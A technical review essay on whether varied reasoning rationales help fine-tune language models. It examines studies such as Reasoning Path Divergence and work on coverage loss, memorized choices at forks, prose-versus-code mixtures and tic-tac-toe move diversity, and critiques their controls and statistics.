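In the self-training loops, problems with more varied solutions usually had more solutions too, and the same is true of most studies in which a larger teacher model writes the rationales. Any rise in accuracy in these studies could come from the variety or simply from the additional text. Separating the two requires a fixed training budget, where each extra explanation of one problem replaces other training data.

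### Extra rationales are also extra text

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) found that fine-tuning small models on several rationales per question, sampled from a much larger model, improved accuracy substantially. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) also found that small models needed many sampled rationales per question. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sampled many solutions to each GSM8K training problem and kept the correct ones whose calculations differed. Pooling such solutions from several models raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 49.3%.

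None of these main results controls for the size of the training set, which grew with every rationale added to the same questions. Li, Hessel and colleagues came closest, because they also tried several ways of cutting their collection down to equal numbers of rationales per question, including one that favored diversity. But every version still had several rationales per question, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the budget for more questions would have worked better.

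Suppose the baseline is 300 problems with one solution each, and the model trains on them 12 times. The several ways to move to three solutions per problem each change something besides variety.

| Training set | Problems | Solutions | Passes | Solutions read in total | Other change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | none |
| Add two solutions to every problem | 300 | 900 | 12 | 10,800 | three times as much training |
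| Keep 300 solutions | 100 | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | a third as many problems |
| Keep the problems and the amount of training | 300 | 900 | 4 | 3,600 | each solution repeated less often |

The early studies are closest to the second row. The third row trades problems directly against solutions, and *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade with these same numbers. The last row replaces repeated text with new text, which also reduces memorization.

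### Comparing two solutions step by step

The data came from OpenThoughts3, a public collection with 53,125 mathematics problems and 16 long solutions to each. Picking solutions that differ in strategy requires a way to measure the difference. A common method converts each whole solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and takes the cosine distance between two embeddings. This works badly on solutions thousands of tokens long, because most of the text is calculation and commentary. Across 8,986 pairs of solutions to the same problems, nearly all the distances were between 0.00 and 0.04.

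Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) compares summaries of the steps instead. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reduces each solution to between three and five steps. Its instructions tell it to leave out the particular numbers but name the method, as in "combine the individual rates to find the total work rate". A second model turns each step into an embedding. If the shorter summary has steps a₁, …, a_m and the longer one has steps b₁, …, b_n, then

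D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)].

The score is the average distance from each step of the shorter summary to the nearest step in the longer one. If the shorter summary has three steps, at distances of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, the score is 0.25.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1). One solution expands everything and collects terms. The other multiplies only the constants, which gives 1 × (−2) + 3 × (−1) = −5. The whole-text distance between the two solutions is 0.015, higher than for only 44% of pairs, but their RPD is 0.259, higher than for 87%.

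The formula ignores the order of the steps, so a solution that handles Tuesday's tickets before Monday's doesn't count as a new strategy. It also gives a low score to a solution that restates another in more detail. But extra steps in the longer summary don't affect the score, so if a long solution follows the short one's method and then solves the problem again in a different way, the score can be close to zero.

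To test the measure, Ju and colleagues had several methods pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems, then had Qwen3-14B judge whether the two strategies differed. It judged them different in 53% of the pairs picked by RPD, 48% of those picked by embeddings of whole summaries, 44% by a language model choosing directly, 40% by whole-text embeddings, and 27% by random choice. RPD did best of these methods, but almost half of its pairs still shared a strategy according to the judge.

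In many cases there may have been no second strategy to find. When the same judge assessed all the solutions to each problem together, it found only one strategy for 58% of problems. If that were right, no method should find differing pairs on much more than 42% of a random sample, but RPD found them on 53%. The judge had different instructions in the two tests and probably applied a looser standard to pairs. Neither the 58% nor the 53% is a reliable measure of how many problems have more than one strategy, although the ranking of the methods may still be right.

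### Choosing the problems and the solutions

From an initial 10,000 problems, Ju and colleagues kept about 1,600 that had at least ten complete solutions of manageable length. They then ranked the problems by how far the most unusual solution lay from the rest:

score = maxᵢ [average of D(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) over all j ≠ i].

Suppose nine of ten solutions are identical and the tenth is 0.3 away from each of them. The average over all 45 pairs is only 0.06, because 36 pairs have distance zero. The score above is 0.3, so a single alternative still affects the ranking.

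For each of the 100 top-ranked problems, the procedure starts with the solution that has the highest average distance from all the others, then adds two more, one at a time. The paper gives two rules for adding them, which can lead to different selections. Under the rule in the main text, the next solution is the one with the highest average distance from those already chosen. Under the rule in the pseudocode, it is the one farthest from its nearest chosen solution. Suppose the chosen solutions A and B are 0.4 apart, C duplicates A, and D is 0.15 from both A and B. The average distance is 0.2 for C and 0.15 for D, so the first rule adds the duplicate. The distance to the nearest chosen solution is 0 for C and 0.15 for D, so the second rule adds D, which is the better choice if the aim is three strategies.

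### Three hundred solutions, divided differently

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no instruction training, for 12 passes over 300 solutions. The results below are averages over four runs on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark.

| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.1% | 64.4% | 75.0% |
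| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 68.7% | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three solutions selected by RPD | 50.9% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| 100 problems selected by RPD, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 67.9% | 78.4% |
| 100 problems and three solutions each, all selected by RPD | 52.6% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
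| 225 problems, all 16 solutions each, one pass | 47.2% | 66.6% | 77.8% |

Training on three random solutions per problem did no better than training on one at either end of the range of attempts. The difference at 16 attempts amounts to one problem in one of the four runs. Three solutions scored 1.7 points higher at four attempts but 0.9 lower at two. This is less surprising given that two random solutions to a problem used different strategies only 27% of the time, so for most problems the three solutions were closer to three wordings of one method.

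The fully selected set beat one random solution per problem by 3.4 points at one attempt, 4.7 at four and 1.9 at 16. Averaged over this test and two others, OlympiadBench and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24), the gain at 16 attempts was 2.8 points. The largest gain was 4.99 points on AIME24, but with only 30 problems, that is one and a half more solved per run. On the MATH problems, the 1.9 points correspond to two and a half more solved per run. The tables don't show the spread between runs, and differences of this size could easily be partly due to chance.

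Ju and colleagues say the benefit appears with more attempts, since the two approaches performed similarly at pass@1 across the benchmarks. On the hardest MATH problems, however, the gain was larger at one attempt than at sixteen. That result is at least as strong evidence for improved competence as for improved exploration.

The set with all 16 solutions controls for quantity. The model trained once on its 3,600 solutions, which took as many weight updates as 12 passes over the 300 in the selected set. The larger set had twelve times as many distinct solutions and more than twice as many problems, but the model trained on it scored lower on every measure, so adding solutions indiscriminately was not enough. But the larger set also skipped the quality filters and never repeated a solution, so selection for diversity isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

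### What the selection contributed

In the ablations (runs that remove one part of a method), replacing three random solutions with three that used different strategies improved pass@1 on the selected problems by 2.8 points, pass@4 by 3.7 and pass@16 by 0.9. This is the study's best evidence that differences in strategy helped, because the problems and the number of solutions stayed the same. On random problems, the same replacement improved pass@1 by 1.9 points but made little difference to pass@4 or pass@16, probably because many of those problems had only one available strategy.

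Selecting the problems added 1.1 points at pass@16 when the solutions were random, whereas selecting the solutions added 0.2 when the problems were random. The comparison with one solution per problem doesn't account for this effect. Its baseline used random problems, and problems that allow several methods may simply be better training material. A set of 300 problems selected by RPD, with one solution each, would have tested this, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

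Results from the other selection methods also raise doubt about whether varied strategies drive coverage. Training sets chosen with whole-text embeddings, summary embeddings or a language model all reached between 77.4% and 77.8% at 16 attempts, hardly better than random selection. Yet 40 to 48% of the pairs these methods picked used different strategies, far more than chance and not much less than with RPD. If that variety drove coverage, one would expect these sets to show a good part of RPD's gain. At one attempt, the summary embeddings did nearly match RPD, at 52.2% compared with 52.6%.

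The model's own outputs became only slightly more varied. Ju and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per test problem and measured the average RPD between the correct ones. On problems that a model solved 2 to 12 times, the score was 15.8 for the model trained on selected solutions and 15.2 for the one trained on single solutions. On problems solved 13 times or more, the model trained on selected solutions scored lower, at 12.6 against 13.3. They interpret this as the model trying different methods on hard problems and using one method on easy ones. That would be sensible, but it also means that training on deliberately different solutions didn't stop the model from settling on one method for problems it could usually solve. The comparison is also imprecise, because each model's own success rate determined which problems belonged to which group.

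The model trained on selected solutions kept its lead after both models went through reinforcement learning on older competition problems, scoring higher at every number of attempts on all three benchmarks. On the hardest MATH problems it scored 61.2% at one attempt and 82.1% at sixteen, compared with 56.7% and 79.1% for the other model. On AIME24 it scored 17.5% and 36.7%, compared with 15.8% and 32.5%. This fits Dang and colleagues' analysis that reinforcement learning can use the variety present at the start but can't add to it. The selected problems could also account for some of the lead.

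### A bound based on coverage

*Reasoning Path Divergence* is an empirical study and doesn't explain why a few different rationales should help with others that the model wasn't trained on. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem about this. The task is to predict whether an image makes a given message, such as "Make coffee at home", more persuasive. Untrained models often answer yes just because the picture shows a coffee machine.

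Teacher models wrote the training rationales from seven prompts. The prompts differ in whether the rationale gives only evidence for the correct label or also considers evidence against it, and in whether it discusses the whole scene or particular details. Here "coverage" means how well a chosen set of rationales represents the other valid ones, not the share of problems a model can solve.

For one image and message, let C be the set of all valid rationales for the correct label, and let S be the ones chosen for training. Let ψ(r) be the embedding of rationale r, and ℓ(r) the model's loss on it. The coverage radius ρ(S) is the greatest distance from any rationale in C to its nearest neighbor in S. The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the embedding, so that for some constant L and any two valid rationales,

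|ℓ(r) − ℓ(r′)| ≤ L · ‖ψ(r) − ψ(r′)‖.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The conclusion is that

max ℓ(r) over C ≤ max ℓ(s) over S + L · ρ(S).

Any valid rationale r has some chosen rationale s within distance ρ(S). By the assumption, the loss on r exceeds the loss on s by at most L · ρ(S). The loss on s is at most the maximum over S, which gives the bound. If two sets fit equally well, the one with the smaller radius has the smaller upper bound.

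The theorem covers other rationales for the same image and message but does not extend to new images, and a low loss on rationales does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Broadening the set of rationales can lower the bound's second term but raise its first, because some of the added rationales may be harder to learn. Lee and colleagues therefore present the bound as a motivation for their method.

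### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem requires every chosen rationale to be valid. When Lee and colleagues sampled the training rationales for four student models, GPT-6 Astra classified 80% to 86% of them as grounded in the image. Astra was stricter than human annotators in a separate check of 300 rationales, rejecting 53 while the majority of three annotators rejected 29. Even by the human standard, about one rationale in ten made claims that the image didn't support.

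Smoothness is harder to establish, and the experiments on coverage don't measure L. The SFT loss depends on exact wording, which an embedding is supposed to ignore. Suppose two 30-token paraphrases have embeddings 0.2 apart, and the model has memorized one of them. It gives each token of the memorized text a probability of 0.99 and the tokens of the other an average probability of 0.5. The losses are 0.3 and 20.8, so L must be at least 20.5/0.2, or about 102. With a coverage radius of 0.5, the second term of the bound is then at least 51, which is the loss of a 30-token text whose tokens have an average probability of about 0.18. The bound would still hold even if the model gave some valid rationales very low probabilities. Memorization loosens the bound further by lowering the loss on the training text faster than on its paraphrases, which increases L.

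Lee and colleagues measured coverage as the average distance from the pool of teacher rationales to a selected subset, using the pool as a substitute because nobody can list every valid rationale. Choosing three rationales that varied along both axes gave cosine distances of 0.117 for one teacher and 0.121 for the other, which were 13% and 21% lower than the 0.134 and 0.154 obtained when the choice varied along only one. With two rationales per image, the reductions were 7% and 15%. However, the same prompts produced the whole pool, so a subset drawn from more of the prompt categories will naturally be closer to the rest of it. The measurement also leaves out valid arguments that none of the prompts elicited, and it is an average, while the theorem concerns the worst case.

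They also report that lower coverage distance went with higher accuracy across the individual prompts (rank correlations of 0.955 and 0.786). But each of those training sets had only one rationale per image, and the coverage distance of a single rationale measures how typical it is of the pool. The correlations therefore suggest that typical rationales make good training data, but they don't show that varied ones do.

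### A second comparison at equal budget

The first version of *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* shows how much the budget can matter. It reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images) of 76.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on rationales from all seven prompts, compared with 74.1% for the best single prompt. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the figures were 74.6% and 70.0%. But the combined sets had about 5,700 rationales, while a single prompt could supply at most 820, one for each training image.

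The revised version matches the number of examples and the number of tokens, a stricter control than matching only the number of solutions. It compares rationales that vary along both axes with four sets that vary along only one, using five random seeds.

| Student model | Best set varying on one axis | Both axes | Best set on one axis, after quality control | Both axes, after quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
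| Qwen | 73.7% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| Phi | 69.4% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemma | 71.6% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 67.0% |

With the original rationales, varying both axes rather than one gained between 0.4 and 1.7 points. The test set in the first version had 209 images, so 1.7 points is three or four images. All four models improved, but only slightly. The sets that varied on one axis were already somewhat diverse, so the comparison measures the benefit of more variety rather than the benefit of having any.

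After a GPT model assessed each rationale and those with faults were revised, the gain shrank to between 0.3 and 0.7 points on three models, and on LLaVA the varied set did 1.3 points worse than the best alternative. The results for Phi suggest one reason. Its scores with the four sets on one axis ranged from 61.8% to 69.4% before revision and from 68.9% to 71.4% after. Some prompts had evidently produced poor rationales for that model, and mixing prompts limited the damage. Part of the apparent benefit of diversity may thus be protection against choosing a bad source. That is useful when nobody knows which source is bad, but it should matter less as rationales improve.

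In the revised version, models trained on varied rationales also have accuracy comparable to models trained on labels alone, whereas the first version reported gains of 3.5 and 2.5 points. So even varied rationales did little for accuracy on this task, but they made the models' explanations more consistent with their answers and better grounded in the images.

### Fewer problems and weaker alternatives

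The usefulness of another solution to the same problem depends on how much it repeats the others. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this that treats each rationale as a noisy signal of what the model should learn. If m rationales each have noise variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is c, the variance of their average is

(σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)c).

Three rationales with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to a third of a single rationale's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 independent rationales, and at 0.9 only 1.07. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so it doesn't directly measure the value of adding a new problem. But it shows that near-duplicate rationales waste most of the budget they use, and a new problem at least adds new content.

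Ju and colleagues varied the trade while keeping 300 solutions in total and selecting both problems and solutions by RPD.

| Solutions per problem | Problems | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 52.4% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 52.6% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 75 | 52.2% | 70.9% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 60 | 53.9% | 67.7% | 78.5% |

They conclude that three solutions per problem worked best for this dataset, and that using more sacrifices breadth. The differences at 16 attempts are small, though, and pass@1 was highest with five solutions and only 60 problems. Cutting the number of problems by more than half did surprisingly little harm. One reason may be that the untrained model already solved 75% of the test problems within 16 attempts, so it probably learned little new mathematics from the 300 examples. Having fewer problems could do more harm in a larger run meant to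 teach new material. The paper reports that several solutions per problem still beat one with 3,000 training examples, but a reasoning dataset for a large model can contain millions.

Developers with large budgets can add both more problems and more solutions per problem. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company MiniMax on models with 230 billion parameters, treats more problems and more correct solutions per problem as complementary ways to scale up reasoning data. According to the report, adding problems improves coverage and generalization, especially when the new problems fill gaps in difficulty. Because the recipe expands both, it doesn't show which is the better use of a limited budget. The controlled studies also don't show that extra solutions help most on unfamiliar kinds of problems, because *Reasoning Path Divergence* mainly tests on mathematics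 problems like those in training, and the persuasion study tests new messages within the same task.

The alternatives may also be worse than the solution they displace. OpenThoughts3 has no reference answers, so Ju and colleagues could not check the solutions against them. Their filter used Qwen3-14B to check the last 500 tokens of a solution for a clear final answer, right or wrong. Then selecting the most unusual solution could favor mistakes, since a wrong solution often differs from all the others. DIVE removes outliers first for much the same reason.

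The paper's second example of two different strategies shows the danger. The problem asks for the largest real a such that ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution writes a as a function of x and sets its derivative to zero, and the other finds the line y = ax tangent to the curve y = x³ + 1. Both give a = 3/∛4, about 1.89. But the equation is cubic in x, so it has a real solution for every real a, and there is no largest a. Both solutions are therefore invalid, yet the pair has an RPD of 0.274, higher than 90% of pairs.

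## Mixing reasoning modes within a problem or across problems

A developer who has chosen a mixture of rationales, say half prose and half program code, still has to decide how to distribute them across problems. Every problem can appear with both kinds of solution (problem-level diversity), or half the problems can have a prose solution and the other half a program (data-level diversity). The overall proportions are the same either way. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues compare the two arrangements and attribute the difference to the choices that training texts leave unexplained.

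### Choices without a stated reason

Solutions in a training set usually record only what worked. A solution to the theatre problem that starts with Monday's takings doesn't include the writer's reason for starting there instead of adding up the tickets. Nguyen and colleagues call such a point a fork, meaning that several continuations are viable and the preceding text doesn't contain enough information for a model to learn which comes next. A fork can concern a single algebraic step or the whole approach, such as whether to reason in prose or write a Python program.

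They hypothesize that a model trained on many forks learns features that happened to accompany one choice in the training data, rather than a general rule for choosing. The model would then become confident in those features and stop producing the alternatives.

This definition covers two different situations. In the first, only one continuation leads to the answer, and the solution leaves out the work of finding it, as in the paper's graph task. In the second, every continuation works and there may be no reason for the choice, as in the paper's experiment with prose and code.

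### A fork with one wrong branch

The graph task gives a list of definitions and asks for the value of one variable. A small problem of this kind would be:

p = 4; r = p + 3; s = r + 6; t = p + 5; u = t + 2. What is u?

Two chains start from p, one through r to s and the other through t to u. A forward solution starts from the known value, p, so its first line must compute either r or t. The training solution computes t = 9 and then u = 11, without showing how the writer knew to avoid r. A reverse solution starts from the target, u, and substitutes definitions to get u = t + 2, then u = p + 7 = 11. This requires no choice between chains because each variable has only one definition.

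Nguyen and colleagues used two chains of ten steps each. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 examples for 16 epochs and tested them on 1,000 new problems. With reverse solutions, both models soon reached nearly perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, with steeper falls at larger k. By the end, the models gave high probability to their chosen branch whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the definitions could change which branch a model took. Reinforcement learning after one epoch of SFT produced the same contrast, with coverage shrinking only for the model trained on forward solutions.

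Bachmann and Nagarajan had introduced this kind of graph in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). On graphs with d branches, models that fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly still chose the right branch on new graphs only about one time in d. Reversing the path made the task easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to how the models are trained, which is to predict each token from the correct text before it. Once the first step of the path is given, each later step only requires looking up one definition. The model learns those lookups quickly, and after that it learns nothing more from them about the path as a whole. Only the first step still requires finding the whole path, and a single token is very little feedback for learning a search of many steps.

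In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) disputes part of this account. A model trained to output only the first step, which removes the easy lookups, failed just as badly. Frydenlund attributes much of the difficulty to the shuffled order of the connections and to overfitting. Almost every graph in the training data appeared with only one target, so the model could use many accidental features of the graph to predict the target. Adding copies of the same graph with other targets reduced the overfitting. In an easier version of the task with four branches, where the connections within each branch stayed in order, successful runs rose from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11. With fully shuffled connections, the same type of model never learned the task, even when it stopped overfitting.

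Those extra examples add variety by changing the question rather than the rationale. They show the model that the right branch depends on the target, which a second solution to the same question could not show.

### Adding the reason for the choice

A reverse solution has no fork, but it also differs from a forward one by substituting expressions instead of adding numbers. To control for this second difference, Nguyen and colleagues also tested solutions that kept the forward order but began with a reason for the branch, listing the variables that the target depends on and then naming the branch to take.

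| Model | Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 74% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16 | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | 32% | 48% | 79% | 94% |
| EvoLM-1B | 16 | 80% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage no longer fell with further training. EvoLM-1B is more informative because it still failed on a fifth of its attempts at the end of training. If every problem had the same 80% chance of success, two attempts would solve 1 − 0.2² = 96% of problems, which is close to the measured 94%. If the model had been locked into wrong branches on a fifth of the problems, a second attempt would have added almost nothing.

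However, the control is less independent of the reverse solutions than it looks. In the paper's example, the reason lists the variables in order from the target back to the start, so it is the reverse solution without the arithmetic. The control shows that forward calculation does no harm once the model has traced the path backward, but not that any explanation would work. A sentence such as "this branch looks more promising" would only move the fork earlier in the text.

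### Prose and code in equal parts

To study how models choose freely between two valid modes, Nguyen and colleagues combined two public collections of solutions to GSM8K training problems, one in prose and the other in Python. Each training set had equal numbers of prose and code solutions. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and each generated 64 solutions to every test problem.

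With data-level diversity, pass@1 improved throughout training, while pass@k at high k rose at first and then fell sharply. Performance was stable from epoch to epoch with problem-level diversity, dropping only slightly at high k. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't quantify the gap.

Under data-level diversity, the share of code among a problem's samples moved toward 0 or 1, so the model wrote almost only programs for some problems and almost only prose for others. Under problem-level diversity, the model kept using both modes on most problems. Counting modes over the whole test set would miss this difference, because a model locked into code on half the problems and prose on the other half looks balanced overall. A repeat with Olmo 3 7B gave the same pattern.

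The two training sets may have differed in more than arrangement. The paper matches the proportions of prose and code but doesn't report how many problems and solutions each set contained, so the problem-level set may have had fewer problems or more solutions. The experiment also had no set with prose alone or code alone, so it doesn't show whether a mixture is better than a single mode.

### Why repetition leads to memorized choices

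The SFT loss explains why the arrangement could matter so much. Let q be the probability that the model begins a program, so that 1 − q is the probability that it begins in prose. If a problem appears with both solutions, the average loss at the fork is

L(q) = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. At q = 0.9 it rises to 1.20. Further training cannot bring it below 0.69 because the same input precedes both continuations.

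Now suppose each problem appears with only one solution. If the model uses the same q for every problem, the best value is again ½, with a loss of 0.69. A model that recognizes individual problems can lower the loss by setting q close to 1 for those that came with a program and close to 0 for those that came with prose. If it gives the recorded mode a probability of 0.9 each time, the loss at the fork is 0.11, and with complete memorization it approaches zero. Since the assignment of modes to problems follows no useful rule, the model can reduce this part of the loss only by memorizing.

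The derivation applies to the training problems. On a new problem, the model has nothing to recall, but features it used to recognize training problems, such as a name or the order of two facts, can still occur and lead it to choose one mode confidently without good reason. Coverage first rises and then falls because the model can learn the overall proportions early but needs repeated passes to memorize individual problems.

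The same reasoning suggests that data-level diversity should do less damage when a model sees each problem only once or twice. The paper's experiments used small models and, in the graph task, up to 16 passes over a small dataset, both of which favor memorization. Larger models can memorize in fewer passes, but their developers usually have many more problems to train on, so the effect could be weaker or stronger at that scale.

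### What an arbitrary choice costs

The cost is easiest to calculate for two branches of which one is correct. Assume the model makes no mistakes after the fork. If it samples the branches evenly, then

pass@k = 1 − (1/2)^k.

If it commits to an arbitrary branch on each problem, further attempts only repeat that branch, and average pass@k stays at ½ for every k. Between these extremes, if the model gives probability c to its preferred branch and that branch is right half the time, then

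pass@k = 1 − ½[c^k + (1 − c)^k].

| Probability of the preferred branch | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 78.5% | 98.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Single-attempt accuracy is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to detect the loss. This is an extreme case of the drift that Dang and colleagues measured during SFT.

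Confidence is worth having when there is evidence behind it. Suppose the problem gives the model reason to think that branch A is right with probability r = 0.8. With one attempt, it should always choose A and succeed 80% of the time. With k attempts (k at least 2), the share q of samples that should go to A satisfies

q / (1 − q) = (r / (1 − r))^(1/(k−1)).

For k = 8 this gives q ≈ 0.55 and a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 80% for a model that always chooses A. On a single attempt, though, a model with the same q succeeds only 53% of the time. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for longer lists of possible answers, and they also find that the best level of confidence declines as the number of attempts grows.

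Problem-level diversity can teach a model to hedge between reasoning modes. If every problem comes with one prose solution and one program, the data don't show which mode suits which problem, so the model hedges even where code is clearly better. Hedging helps with exploration, since another attempt may use the other mode, but it is not the same as recognizing that a template doesn't fit and switching to one that does.

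### A single template that preserves coverage

The graph results fit poorly with the idea that diversity is what protects against lock-in. The reverse solutions all start from the target and substitute one definition per line until only the known value remains. They are as uniform as the forward solutions, yet the models trained on them kept nearly perfect coverage. More variety at the first step of the forward solutions wouldn't have helped, because the only other branch leads to the wrong variable.

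The certified rationales of Poesia and colleagues also had a uniform layout and produced transferable skills. Both cases suggest that uniformity is harmful when the template makes a choice without explaining it. Showing several continuations keeps that choice open. Explaining the choice, or using a method that doesn't involve it, removes the need for a second template to provide coverage on that task.

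Working backward succeeds on every problem in the graph task because every variable has exactly one definition. The experiment didn't include questions such as "which variables change if p changes?", which would call for working forward. A score near 100% also doesn't show whether a model can still use other methods. The reverse template is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that coverage always requires varied rationales, but it provides little evidence about competition mathematics, where no single method works on every problem.

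### Stating the mode in the prompt

Specifying the reasoning mode in the prompt can also settle a fork. Hybrid models can either reason at length or answer directly, and the user selects the mode with a control token. The two solutions to a training question then follow different inputs, so the loss at the fork can approach zero without the model memorizing individual questions. If the derivation is right, showing both modes for the same question should no longer have an advantage when control tokens are used.

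The results in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) are consistent with that. With 40,000 training examples, models that saw both modes for each question scored 85% when reasoning and 62% when answering directly, compared with 84% and 61% for models that saw different questions in each mode. The direct answers were also much shorter when the questions differed, so the paper recommends against pairing both modes with the same question. These scores are accuracies, so they don't show how pairing affects coverage, but they mean that problem-level diversity isn't a good rule for every mixture.

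A control token can switch a model between reasoning and direct answering only if the model follows it. According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), released hybrid models follow the token only partially, and their direct mode resembles a milder form of the reasoning mode.

### Forcing a different first token

A model often settles on a whole approach in its first word or two. Nguyen and colleagues saw this in small models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, some of which reason straight through to an answer while others stop to check and backtrack. Models made to begin with "Okay" usually produced long, self-checking reasoning, while those made to begin with "To" produced shorter reasoning. Depending on the opening, accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

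Neither mode was best for every problem. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one model answered 116 by default, but when its response began with "Okay", it worked through the carrying and got the correct answer, 146. When asked for the capital of Greece, another model answered Athens if its response began with "The", but if it began with "Okay", the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki. The models often defaulted to the less suitable mode, checking too little on unfamiliar arithmetic and too much on simple facts. However, these models were already trained, and nobody varied their training data, so the mixture of styles is only a plausible cause.

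The authors then tested whether forcing the first token could restore lost coverage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B on mathematics problems until pass@k on GSM8K began to decline. At test time, they sampled the first token uniformly from the model's eight most probable candidates, then let the model continue as usual. This gave substantially higher pass@k than ordinary sampling in the later epochs. They conclude that training had suppressed the alternative solutions without erasing them.

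Extra randomness alone could explain such a gain, so they also compared the method with high-temperature sampling. The results after eight epochs follow.

| Model | Sampling | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Forced first token | 42% | 73% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Temperature 1.3 | 41% | 72% | 86% | 90% |
| EvoLM-1B | Forced first token | 17% | 48% | 70% | 79% |
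| EvoLM-1B | Temperature 1.3 | 15% | 46% | 70% | 80% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the first-token method as consistently better, but at this stage it leads by at most two points, and for EvoLM-1B the lead disappears by 32 attempts. The larger leads come from early epochs, before there was much lost coverage to recover. After one epoch, EvoLM-1B scored 34% at eight attempts with the first-token method and 26% with the other. Both methods bring correct answers back, which supports the claim that the alternatives survive, but the comparison is only weak evidence that the first token is the critical place. Pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, so it doesn't show whether the recovered solutions use different strategies.

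### Several best moves in a board game

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, by Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, compares variety with a single canonical choice, whereas the GSM8K experiment compared two arrangements of a mixture. The model, Qwen3-8B, is somewhat larger than the one in that experiment. The tasks are tic-tac-toe and three variants, such as a game on a five-by-five board where four marks forming a square win. A solver program finds the best moves in each position, and there are often several.

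Both training sets contained the same positions and the same number of examples. For a position with three optimal moves, one set had three examples, each with a different move, and the other used the same move in all three. Each set came in two versions, one with only the move and one with a reasoning trace that assesses every legal move and lists the optimal ones before choosing.

In the single-move sets, the chosen move was always the first in the solver's list, a hidden rule that a model could learn without memorizing individual positions. These sets are therefore closer to one template than to data-level diversity. Picking one optimal move at random for each position would have tested the memorization argument more directly.

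Sha and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero for a player that always makes the same move in a given position and highest for one that spreads its moves evenly. Better play naturally lowers entropy, because a good player avoids bad moves. To allow for this, they calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. In a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, a player that chooses an optimal move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

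h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With six legal moves and three optimal ones, a player that never errs can still have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

Models trained on a single move dropped far below this ceiling within the first few epochs, often long before they played accurately. Models trained on all the optimal moves stayed closer to it. When the examples included reasoning traces, the models trained on all the optimal moves were about as accurate on the training positions as the single-move models and kept much more variety in all four games. On new positions, they also kept more variety and remained competitive in accuracy. Without traces, training on all the optimal moves often reduced accuracy.

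The traces explain why the bad moves are bad, but they give no reason to prefer one good move over another. Even so, single-move training with traces left the models almost deterministic, so the explanations didn't keep the models varying their choice among the good moves.

It is less clear whether the extra variety is useful. A player loses nothing by always choosing the same one of several equally good moves, and the models trained on all the optimal moves were competitive in playing strength but not clearly stronger. The paper argues that varied play would help later reinforcement learning, but didn't test this. It varied the final move, not the method of reasoning that led to it.

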